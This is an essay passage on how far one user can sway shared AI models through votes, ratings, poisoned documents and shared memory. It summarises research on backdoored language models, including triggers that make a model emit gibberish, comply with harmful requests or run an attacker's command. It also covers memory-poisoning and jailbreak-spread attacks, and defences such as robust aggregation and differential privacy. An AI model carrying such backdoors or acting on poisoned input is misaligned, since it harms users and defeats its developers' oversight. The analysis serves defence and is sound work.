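Arithmetic limits how far an average can move, but a decision based on the average can still change abruptly. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes (three in every 100,000) could change which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. They used an approximation like an influence function to pick the votes that mattered most, then removed those votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry scores exactly. The reported changes are therefore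 certain, although the search may miss others. No cheating was needed to change the ranking, because the leading models' scores were very close.

The chosen votes may come from more than one person, and a change of leader matters more on a leaderboard than in training. If a reward gap moves from +0.001 to −0.001, the leaderboard has a new winner. The same shift in a tuned model would be too small for anyone to notice. Even with a penalty as weak as $\tau = 0.1$, a model that gave both responses equally often before tuning would go from giving the first response 50.25% of the time to 49.75%.

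Two other gaps in the one-in-$n$ argument are more serious.

### A contribution with no upper limit

Averaging over many users limits one user's influence only if the size of each contribution is limited. Suppose 1,000 phones with equal amounts of data take part in federated averaging, and 999 of them report changes to one weight that average +0.02. The owner of the last phone wants the shared weight to move by −1. If the server averages whatever it receives, her phone can send −1,019.98, which makes the average exactly −1. She could do the same for every weight and so determine the whole model. A server can reject a number like that, and robust aggregation methods do this more systematically.

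A pairwise comparison is harder to abuse because the gradient of its Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score gap never exceeds 1 in magnitude, however badly the current scores fit the comparison. But this limit applies to each comparison separately, so a user who submits many of them can still have a large effect.

### Influence is local

The other gap remains even if nobody cheats or rates too often. Suppose the pool holds a million ratings, and 200 of them are the lorry driver's comparisons of the two quarry routes. She prefers the north road in 180 of them. Her ratings make up 0.02% of the pool, but nobody else has compared those routes. If the starting model recommends them equally often and $\tau = 1$, her ratings raise the north road's share of recommendations from 50% to 89%. If she had rated a different pair of routes with the same split, and other people had already compared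 that pair 100,000 times and split evenly, her ratings would have moved the result by 0.08 percentage points.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give a formula for this effect. They assume that each person's utility from a response is a weighted sum of known features, and that training fits one set of weights $\hat\theta$ to everybody's comparisons. If the operator puts a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ on one comparison, the fitted weights move at the rate

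$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = \big(p_{\text{user}} - p_{\text{model}}\big)\, H^{-1}\alpha$$

Here $p_{\text{user}}$ is the user's probability of choosing the first response, $p_{\text{model}}$ is the fitted model's prediction, and $\alpha$ is the difference between the two responses' features. A user who agrees with the model has no effect. A user who disagrees has a large effect if few other comparisons involve the same features, because $H$ is then small in that direction and its inverse is large. For example, one subject might have 200 comparisons and another 100,000, with each subject having its own feature. If the user disagrees with the model equally on both, one more comparison moves the fit 500 times as far on the first subject as on the second.

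A starting model that strongly favours the south road can reduce this effect. If it recommends the north road only 1% of the time, the same 200 ratings raise that to just 7.5%. Real models also share features between subjects. Other drivers' ratings of steep, narrow roads would affect the quarry recommendation even if none of them had been near the quarry, and her ratings would slightly affect recommendations about steep, narrow roads elsewhere.

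Large local influence isn't always domination, either. If the other lorry drivers who use the quarry would also choose the north road, she has taught the model something useful that nobody else had contributed. If they would hate it, she has dominated one narrow subject, perhaps without meaning to, though her ratings look the same in both cases.

### One exaggerator among 101 drivers

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who deliberately misreport. In its model, $k$ labellers compare pairs of responses. Each response has known features, and each labeller's utility is a weighted sum of them, with her own weights up to some maximum size. One existing method estimates each labeller's weights separately, adds up the resulting utilities and chooses the response with the highest total. It allows for uncertainty in the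 estimates, but this no longer matters with unlimited data.

The central example has three features. For a numerical version, suppose 101 drivers must share one route and the method accepts weights of up to 10.

| | Time saved | Passes a café | Green road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Route B | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| True weights of each of 100 drivers | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| True weights of the last driver | 0 | 1 | 0 |
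| Weights the last driver reports | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If everyone is honest, route A scores 100 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9, and route B scores 0.1, so the method picks A. The last driver wants to pass the café, but exaggerating her love of cafés would raise route B's score only to 10 × 0.1, or 1. Instead, she claims to care strongly about green road signs, which nobody cares about, including her. Route B now scores 10 and wins, and the group's true total utility falls from 9 to 0.1.

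Making the café less important brings the total as close to zero as we like. This is what Kleine Buening and colleagues mean when they say that one strategic labeller can make the learned behaviour almost arbitrarily bad. The lie is easy to tell, because under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone with a weight of 10 on green signs picks the route that has them 99.995% of the time if the routes are otherwise alike. The last driver only has to pick that route every time.

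The example depends on the other drivers caring very little compared with the maximum weight the method accepts. If time saved had a weight of 1 for each of them, route A would score 90 and her 10 would not change the result. They could also protect themselves by exaggerating, but then the estimates would no longer show how strongly anyone felt.

Ordinary pooled training would resist this lie. If all 101 drivers compare A with B equally often, the 100 with a mild preference choose A about 52% of the time and the last driver always chooses B. Route A still wins 51.7% of the comparisons. The manipulation works on a method that tries to measure how much each person cares and relies on that measurement. But ordinary pooling ignores how much people care, which is also why it misses a lorry driver's strong need.

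Trying to protect the worst-off labeller doesn't remove the incentive to lie. In a two-person example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, one labeller raises her utility from 0.5 to 0.75 by pretending to dislike a feature she is indifferent to. The same lie works whether the method maximises total utility or the utility of the worst-off labeller.

### The price of making honesty the best policy

An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the other people report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ labellers, a strategyproof method can achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare in the worst case. For 100 labellers, that limit is 1%, and collecting more comparisons doesn't raise it.

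The proof relies on a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. It shows that if a voting rule involves no chance, lets at least three options win and is strategyproof, it must be a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof because nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less, but a third option makes tactics like the one with the ferry possible.

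To apply this to preference tuning, Kleine Buening and colleagues start with an arbitrary election. They represent each candidate as a response with its own feature. Each voter gets a utility of 1 from their favourite, just under 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the others. They then imagine running a strategyproof training method on these preferences and declaring the response it picks the winner. This procedure is a voting rule, and it is strategyproof because the training method is. The theorem implies that the training method either behaves as a dictatorship or has at most two responses it can ever pick.

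If the method is a dictatorship, the dictator might like the coast road slightly more than the ring road, while the other 99 drivers put the ring road first and the coast road last. The method then picks the coast road, which has a total utility of 1, when the ring road would have given almost 100. A method that can only choose between two particular routes does no better, because it fails whenever the drivers agree on a third and a fourth route and have almost no use for those two.

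Adding chance to the rule doesn't help. Gibbard later showed that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules restricted to two fixed options. Suppose each of 100 drivers most likes the road past her own house, and all of them rank the ring road a very close second. The ring road again gives a total of nearly 100 and every other road about 1, but a lottery over dictatorships never picks it, because each driver would choose the road past her own house. A rule restricted to two options might pick the ring road, but with enough possible roads there is always one that such rules hardly ever pick, and in the worst case that road is the compromise.

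The proof assumes that people could rank the responses in any order, which is why it gives each response its own feature. It also requires that telling the truth be each person's best strategy whatever the others report, and it rules out paying people to be truthful. Relaxing these conditions can help. When features can vary independently, Kleine Buening and colleagues' median-based method is approximately strategyproof and loses much less.

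### A dictator drawn by lot

A random dictatorship picks one person by lottery and follows her preferences. It is strategyproof because your report matters only if the lottery picks you, and then it decides the outcome, so you gain nothing by lying. This holds even if some people have more tickets than others, provided the operator fixes the numbers in advance and doesn't base them on what people report.

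Random dictatorship is less extreme than its name suggests. Under a fixed dictatorship of 1,000 users, one person has all the influence. In a lottery with equal tickets, each user has a 0.1% chance of deciding. That is a smaller expected influence than a user who submits many ratings has when every rating counts equally. One user's power also depends on how often the operator draws. If the operator draws once and trains the whole model on the winner's preferences, that user dictates everything from then on, even though everyone had an equal chance of winning. If the operator draws again for each question, each user decides about one response in 1,000.

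Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, before the draw, both versions give every user the same expected welfare. They also show that the operator doesn't need a lottery, because a single model with fixed weights can produce the same welfare through its own randomness. When drivers split 60–40, for example, it can recommend the tunnel 60% of the time. When everyone agrees, the model would have to always give the same response, which it can only approach as its weights keep growing.

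### Voting on one question at a time

These results come from a way of describing models that Wojtowicz and colleagues call impact space. For each question the model will face, they consider two possible responses and take the difference between their features, $\alpha_z$. The model's impact is the average

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(P(\text{model gives the first response}) - \tfrac12\big)\Big]$$

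User $n$'s welfare, measured relative to a coin toss on every question, is $\theta_n^{\top}\psi$, where $\theta_n$ holds her feature weights. Since this is a sum over questions, the operator can settle each one separately. Each user votes for one of the two responses without reporting how strongly she prefers it. The operator can then apply any rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote always wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every such scheme is strategyproof. A user controls only her own votes, and an honest vote can never hurt the response she prefers.

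Majority voting on each question qualifies, and so does random dictatorship, which draws a voter at random each time. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because people whose preferences are sums over two-way questions can't rank whole models in every possible order. However, neither rule accounts for how strongly people feel. Suppose the wrong route costs a lorry driver 10,000 because her lorry hits a low bridge, while avoiding the bridge costs each of 99 car drivers 1. Avoiding the bridge is the best choice, at a total cost of 99. Random dictatorship chooses the route under the bridge 99% of the time, at an expected cost of about 9,900. When welfare is measured relative to a coin toss, random dictatorship's share of the best possible welfare can be arbitrarily close to zero.

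The paper's most useful result for pooled learning is that ordinary RLHF can have the same impact as answering each question by picking a random labeller and copying her choice. This holds if training and use involve the same mix of questions and the model uses the fitted scores unchanged. Under these conditions, people who always choose the response they prefer have no reason to lie, but people whose choices are noisy do, because the formula treats consistent choices as strong preferences. For example, a driver whose honest choice is the ring road 60% of the time gains by choosing it every time.

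But if she is one of 1,000 equally weighted labellers who all answer the same questions, this raises the ring road's share by only 0.04 percentage points. So pooled training isn't strategyproof, but the one-in-$n$ argument still holds as long as everyone's comparisons cover every subject evenly. On a subject where all the comparisons are hers, the "random labeller" is always her, which makes her a fixed dictator for everyone else on that subject.

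Wojtowicz and colleagues also compare models trained with and without each participant and calculate how much every other person gains or loses. Measuring only the size of the change would miss this, because two users might move the model equally far, one helping everyone else and the other harming them. The researchers use the same framework to derive limits on how much any person may lose.

### How closely do real systems fit these models?

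Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted their model to people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the last from 2,387 annotators. In all four datasets, a random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, less than in the theorems' worst case, because none of the datasets contained the severe conflict which that case requires. The researchers modelled preferences as weighted sums of between 5 and 20 features, and they didn't test what people would do if they could gain by lying.

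Real preference tuning changes the network's internal features as well as the weights on them. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that their guarantees are exact only if the features stay fixed while training adjusts a weighted sum of them, and approximate otherwise. The strategic driver also had to know how everyone else would report, how the method combined the reports, and which irrelevant feature would tip the result. Most people who click a thumbs-down know none of this, and many click it only because they are annoyed.

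But worst-case theorems can also make a system look safer than it is. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that such guarantees can be too pessimistic about realistic data and too optimistic once conditions change or people adapt. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, labellers compare a fixed set of examples and can misreport only their preferences. Real products usually lack this restriction. A chatbot's users write their own prompts, so someone who wants to influence the model can look for a subject nobody else asks about and put all her feedback there.

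## Has a single user been shown to change a shared model?

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user who can write prompts and give the responses a thumbs up or down, as people can with many public chatbots, but can't write the responses, see the training data or edit the weights directly. Earlier studies of planted feedback typically assumed an attacker who wrote both the prompt and the response, which an ordinary user can't do.

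The user can only reward what the model has written, so she first has to get it to state the claim she wants to plant. The researchers tested whether suitable prompts could do this, and GPT-5 produced the unwanted content in 43% of its responses, Qwen 2.5-7B in 47% and Zephyr-7B in 68%. They used GPT-5 only for this test and did not train it.

The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated responses. Of these, 1,800 came from a public dataset and represented other users' feedback, while the other 200 represented the attacker's. The training method, KTO, is a form of preference tuning that learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and doesn't need pairwise comparisons. After training, the researchers asked the model ordinary questions without the attacker's prompts.

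They tried to plant three things: the belief that an invented animal called a wag exists, false financial news such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and a tendency to write code that skips a security check. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a sound answer and the planted one. In the open-ended tests, it wrote its own response, and GPT-4o judged whether the response contained the planted content.

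| What was planted | Planted examples | Multiple choice | Open-ended responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | No visible effect |
| False financial news | 200 of 2,000 | 81%, up from 34% | No visible effect |
| False financial news | 100 alongside 10,000 ordinary ones | 73%, up from 34% | – |
| Insecure code | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, different training method | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |
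| False claims, largest amount tried | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |

The two figures for the invented animal come from two versions of the attack, and the version with prompts closer to the test questions produced the higher one. Each question had two options, so at 51% the model, which had nearly always rejected the animal before, was choosing more or less at random. At 65% it favoured the false claim. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60%, so a company that checked only general ability would have seen nothing wrong.

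The researchers also tested an attacker who can write training examples directly. With the same 200 out of 2,000 examples, the model chose the false claim 97% of the time in multiple choice and gave it in 93% of open-ended responses. A user who can only prompt and rate has much less influence. So preference tuning can teach a model new "facts", although Lambert is right that it mainly affects style in normal use.

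### The weaker results

People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the open-ended column matters more than the multiple-choice one. When Hillel and colleagues planted 10% to 40% of the examples in datasets of 1,000 to 5,000, the model still answered questions about the animal or the financial news as it would have before. False claims appeared only when they planted half of 10,000 examples. The claims appeared in 16% of responses, a result the researchers call preliminary. Few users could supply 5,000 ratings, and even fewer could supply half of everyone's feedback.

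Insecure code was much easier to plant, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions with only 200 planted examples. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already does than to introduce a new idea that goes against what it has learned. This fits the earlier point that preference tuning is poor at bringing out responses the starting model almost never gives. The multiple-choice figure for code, 53%, is close to chance, so the open-ended test is better evidence.

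Training settings may also partly explain the gap between the two kinds of test. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, to a fifth of its value in the multiple-choice experiments. They also went through the data three times instead of once. They did this to stop the model collapsing. A developer who trains cautiously for the same reason might see a smaller effect than the multiple-choice tests found.

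Direct preference optimisation had a much smaller effect than KTO on multiple-choice answers. Hillel and colleagues report 11% for the invented animal, but it is unclear whether this is the new rate or the increase over the original model. Either way, it is far below KTO's 51% and 65%. The researchers call the two methods' effects comparable, which seems inconsistent with these results. The planted claim did appear in 5% of open-ended responses, so the attack probably isn't confined to KTO, but its strength seems to depend heavily on the training method.

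### Could one person supply enough ratings?

The financial-news result is the most worrying for a large service. When the attacker's share of the feedback fell from 10% to 1%, and the number of planted examples from 200 to 100, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time, down from 81%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of planted examples matters more than their share. They reason that ordinary ratings are about other subjects and so do little to cancel the planted ones, which is the local influence described in the previous section.

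However, the experiment had no honest users rating the same subject. If a hundred other people had been asking about the share index and rewarding accurate responses, their ratings would have worked against the single user's. A real service would have many such people on a popular subject, but perhaps none on an obscure one.

One person rarely supplies 1% of the feedback in a large service. If a company trains on ten million ratings, 1% is 100,000. A determined user could submit 100, which is 0.001% of the pool and a thousandth of the smallest share Hillel and colleagues tested. If the effect depends on the number of ratings rather than their share, 100 might still be enough on a narrow subject, but an experiment with 10,000 ordinary examples can't show whether they would be.

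In a small service, however, one user could supply a large share of the feedback. The Google developers in Nam and colleagues' study gave only about 200 thumbs ratings in total, so one person who added another 100 would have supplied a third of all the ratings.

The "user" in these experiments was also a script that assembled the planted examples and assigned the ratings, so no person had to keep an account, avoid attracting attention or wait for the next training run. The researchers trained only small open models, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they can't evaluate. They contacted major providers about the problem before publishing. Their experiments show that one source of feedback, using only prompts and ratings, can dominate a small model's behavior on a narrow subject, but not that anyone has done this to a commercial product.

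The best-known case of users corrupting a public chatbot, Microsoft's Tay, involved a group. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, designed it to learn from its conversations, and took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Some of the worst posts repeated text that people had told Tay to repeat, which required no learning. The case is good evidence that a company can underestimate hostile users, but it doesn't show how much one of them could have done alone.

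### 250 documents were enough, whatever the size of the model

A much larger study, at a different stage of training, also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a behaviour during pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

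The researchers wanted the trained model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase, the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. In security research, a hidden behaviour like this is called a backdoor. The researchers chose this simple behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The largest models were therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

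The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250. Its effect was measured by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text, and the increase exceeded 200 in all the models trained on 250 or more poisoned documents. Training on more clean text gave no protection, since those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

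Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in some smaller experiments. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, even when their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

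They also tested fine-tuning, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Here the planted behaviour was more serious, because the model would comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For Llama 3.1 8B, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

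### Why a document is more powerful than a rating

The result with 250 poisoned documents doesn't show that 250 thumbs-ups could do the same. Whoever writes a document chooses every word, and the model trained directly on predicting the poisoned documents, which averaged about 1,680 tokens. A user who rates a response only judges text the model wrote. Preference tuning also usually penalizes moving away from the starting model, while pretraining has no such penalty.

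The trigger makes it even easier to change the model with documents, because hardly any clean text contains the phrase, so little of the training data teaches the model a different response to it. The user in *LLM Hypnosis* used no trigger, because she wanted to change the model's answers to questions that anyone might ask. That would affect more people if it worked, but her ratings had to override what the model had already learned, and they mostly failed to do so in open-ended responses about false facts.

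Web pages and ratings also reach the developer differently. Anyone can publish a web page without an account with an AI company, but the page still has to get into the training data. According to Anthropic's account of the study, getting pages included has been a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make it longer. Ratings usually come through an account, which gives the operator a chance to notice that one person sent hundreds.

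The fine-tuning experiments resemble pooled feedback more than the pretraining experiments do, although the attacker still wrote the responses. The document study mainly adds a reason to distrust arguments based on percentages alone, because a planted behaviour can survive heavy dilution if the other data neither reinforces nor counteracts it.

### Do the 2026 follow-ups agree?

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive later training, or whether more complicated behaviours would need more documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both questions. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent check on the first.

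They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command when certain text appeared. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training. With one kind of trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With a rarer trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

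Still, 0.1% is a lot of text, about 100 million tokens. When the researchers cut the amount to 2,500 documents, one 4-billion-parameter model trained with the rarer trigger ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Souly and colleagues needed just 250 documents to produce gibberish reliably. The comparison is rough because the models, tests and later training differ, but it suggests that some behaviours need more than 250 documents.

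The study can't confirm that the number stays constant as datasets grow, either, because all its models were trained on the same amount of text. At the same share of poisoned data, the larger models were consistently more vulnerable. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. Hu, Hu and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Graf and colleagues, which found that poisoned content can get into realistic collections of web text.

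A theoretical paper might look like a rebuttal because its result depends on the share of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much corrupted pretraining data worsens a model's predictions on clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

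where $C$ and $a$ depend on the size of the model and how long it trains. If $a$ were 2, as the researchers show it generally would be under smooth, well-behaved conditions, cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they explain this with a model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information.

This is compatible with the 250-document result because Halder and colleagues measured general quality, not whether a trigger worked. A tiny amount of bad data may barely affect the model overall and still teach it one narrow behaviour.

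There is still little evidence that poisoning can cause dangerous behaviour in the largest models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible, but points out that making a model produce gibberish is very different from making a frontier model secretly send out private data. Anthropic has a similar reservation about its own study.

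### In a shared memory, one entry can be enough

One user can change a shared memory much more easily. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues described earlier, a single harmless exchange from one user changed more than half of the related tasks the agent later did for other people. This took no retraining or repeated ratings. Many of the failures were wrong answers with no error message.

How often this happened depended on what the first user had said and how the system stored it. The researchers ran tests on two hospital-record datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, and on the simulated Slack workspace. The table shows the share of later runs whose output changed.

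| What the first user's exchange contained | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meaning, such as "last year" for the past 12 months | 59% | 89% | 83% |
| A way of processing data, such as rounding costs | 69% | 67% | 20% |
| A way of working, such as counting each patient only once | 44% | 64% | 67% |

The hospital agent stores each question with background knowledge and the program that answered it, and uses similar records as examples. If a record contains a rounding rule, the agent gets that rule whenever it retrieves the record. A general way of working is harder to capture in one record, which may be why it spread less. The Slack agent reads the whole shared history, so it can pick up one person's habits as if they were the group's. Rounding rarely matters there because most of its outputs are messages, not calculations.

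An attacker can use the same route to cause errors, and Yang and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 in which attackers did. In MINJA, an attacker used only ordinary queries to add misleading records to a shared memory, and the agent later acted on those records for other users. In MURMUR, where users share a conversation instead of a store of records, one participant's messages affected what the agent did for others in the group. Neither attacker needed access to the model or to anyone else's account.

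Contamination can also spread beyond one memory store. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes simulations by Gu and colleagues in which a jailbreak, which gets a model to break its rules, spread through random pairwise chats among up to a million agents. The agents were all copies of one model, so the result doesn't estimate what would happen among different products. But it does show that contamination may affect more people than those who use the original memory.

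Some designs do better at keeping users' information apart. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) reports little leakage of planted personal facts between users of a shared memory. All the users were synthetic, and the researchers warn that their result doesn't justify deploying such a memory without access controls and a privacy review. They add that the system should need people's consent before sharing their experience, and should let them inspect and delete what it has learned from them.

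## What limits one user's influence, and what does the limit cost?

Suppose five drivers report how many minutes a detour adds to their journey: 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The mean is 22, far from every report. The median, or middle value, is 3. If the last driver changes her 100 to a million, the mean rises to 200,002 but the median stays at 3.

Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of contributions that can move the result any distance. For the mean, one contribution is enough, so the share is close to zero with many contributors. For the median, it is about half. Below that share, false reports can still move the median, but the honest reports limit how far. If the last driver reports 0 instead of 100, the median falls from 3 to 2, and no false report from her could move it lower.

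A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops the same share of values from each end and averages the rest. For example, if dropping 20% from each end leaves 2, 3 and 4, the trimmed mean is 3. The median and the trimmed mean are forms of robust aggregation, which limits how far a few extreme contributions can move the result.

### Combining model updates

In federated averaging, one phone among 1,000 could set a weight to any value its owner wanted by sending a huge number. The simplest defence is to replace the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, calculated separately for each weight. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates. If at most $f$ of $m$ phones are bad, Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its $m-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the smallest total. Its guarantee requires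 $2f+2<m$.

| Rule | Result for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 | Share of bad contributors tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22 | None |
| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | 3 | Up to 20% |
| Median | 3 | Just under half |
| Krum, allowing for one bad value | 2 or 3 (a tie) | Just under half |

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin, Chen and colleagues tested the median on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They divided the images among several machines and gave 5% of them false labels, so that a 0 became a 9, a 1 became an 8 and so on. Those machines then computed their updates normally, so they sent no absurdly large numbers. Without false labels, ordinary averaging reached 88.0% accuracy. With them, averaging reached 76.8% and the median reached 87.2%.

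They also calculated how much error remains. With $m$ machines, $n$ examples on each and a bad share $\alpha$, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

if the loss has a single, well-curved minimum. No method can do better than this order. The bad machines cause the part containing $\alpha$, and the rest is ordinary sampling noise. With 1,000 machines holding 100 examples each, one bad machine adds about 3% as much error as the noise does. The median has an extra error of order $1/n$, which matters when each person contributes little data. In return, it works with less well-behaved data, and the operator doesn't need to know how many machines are bad. The trimmed mean is only safe if the operator trims at least as large a share as the attackers make up.

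These guarantees assume that every honest machine draws its examples from the same source, which is reasonable for shuffled images of digits but not for data from different people. Yin and colleagues point out that Krum's theory also assumes an unlimited supply of independent data and gives no estimate of the error when the supply is fixed.

A median or trimmed mean taken weight by weight can also work less well on larger models. An attacker can shift each weight slightly, staying within the range of the honest values, and thousands of small shifts add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) assumes only that honest updates don't vary too much in any direction. Under that assumption, the error of either method can grow with the square root of the number of weights. For a model with 10,000 weights, that can be 100 times the error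 of the best methods, and language models have billions of weights.

### A median for people who might lie

Preference tuning needs a different kind of median because people contribute comparisons, not weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues, who proved that strategyproof preference tuning can lose nearly all the achievable welfare, also proposed a method that avoids much of this loss under an extra assumption. They call it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is here the set of feature weights that makes a labeller's reported choices most probable. The method has four steps:

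1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Form a confidence set around each estimate, which contains the weights she is reporting with high probability. The set shrinks as she supplies more comparisons.
3. Take one possible set of weights from each labeller's confidence set and find the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a range of candidate medians.
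4. Score each possible model by the candidate median that is worst for it, and choose the model with the best worst-case score.

In the earlier example with 101 drivers, 100 cared slightly about saving time, and the other got the route she wanted, which passed a café, by pretending to love green road signs. With plenty of data, the median weights are 0.1 for time saved and zero for both cafés and signs. Route A then scores 0.09 and route B scores zero, so route A is chosen despite her lie.

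The extra assumption is that a model can have more or less of each feature independently of the others. If more than half the labellers want a feature, the median weight is positive and the model provides it. A labeller who also wants the feature can only hurt herself by saying she doesn't. But if features were linked, for example if every café were on a hilly road, a labeller who wanted cafés could gain by pretending to like hills.

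The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimates from limited data contain errors. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons from each labeller, the most a labeller can gain by lying is of the order of $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$. The number $\kappa$ is large when her comparisons leave out features that some possible model could use. If everyone is honest, and leaving aside constants and a similar factor for coverage, the shortfall from the best possible average welfare with $k$ labellers is at most about

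$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The $k$ in front of the second square root greatly increases the amount of data the method needs. To stop that term growing when the number of labellers doubles, each labeller must supply four times as many comparisons, which makes eight times as many in total. With 100 labellers and 20 features, the term falls to 1 only when each labeller has made 200,000 comparisons, far more than ordinary users make. The formula is an upper limit, so the method might need far less data in practice, but Kleine Buening and colleagues ran no experiments.

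The other part, $\sqrt{d/k}$, relies on the median of people's weights settling near their mean as more people join. That fails when a minority cares a lot about something. If 20% of drivers need to avoid low bridges and the rest don't care, the median weight on avoiding them is zero no matter how many drivers take part.

### Clipping and user-level differential privacy

Clipping limits the size of each user's contribution before averaging. If a user's update is $\Delta$, the clipped version is

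$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right)$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is its overall length and $C$ is the longest update allowed. Short updates pass unchanged, and longer ones keep their direction but shrink to length $C$. In the earlier example, where one phone among 1,000 sends −1,019.98, a limit of 0.1 keeps the average at +0.0199, almost exactly the +0.02 that the others wanted.

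Adding random noise after clipping can give a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Researchers designed it to prevent anyone from working out from a trained model whether a particular person's data was used, but it also limits how much that person can change the model. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* states the standard definition. A training procedure $A$ satisfies it if, for any two neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set of outcomes $S$,

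$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

For user-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ by everything one user contributed. $S$ could be all the trained models whose output states that a certain bridge is closed. Under the inequality, adding or removing one user can multiply the probability of getting such a model by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, plus a small $\delta$. This limit applies to every subject at once, including those on which that user is the only contributor.

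The guarantee weakens for groups. Applying the inequality twice, once for each of two users, gives a factor of $e^{2\epsilon}$ and an allowance of $(1+e^{\epsilon})\delta$. For $g$ users the factor is $e^{g\epsilon}$, and one person with $g$ accounts counts as a group of $g$. Suppose that, without a group's data, training has a 1% chance of producing a model that outputs "the bridge is closed." Ignoring $\delta$, the group's data could raise that chance to at most the following:

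| $\epsilon$ | One user | Ten users acting together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
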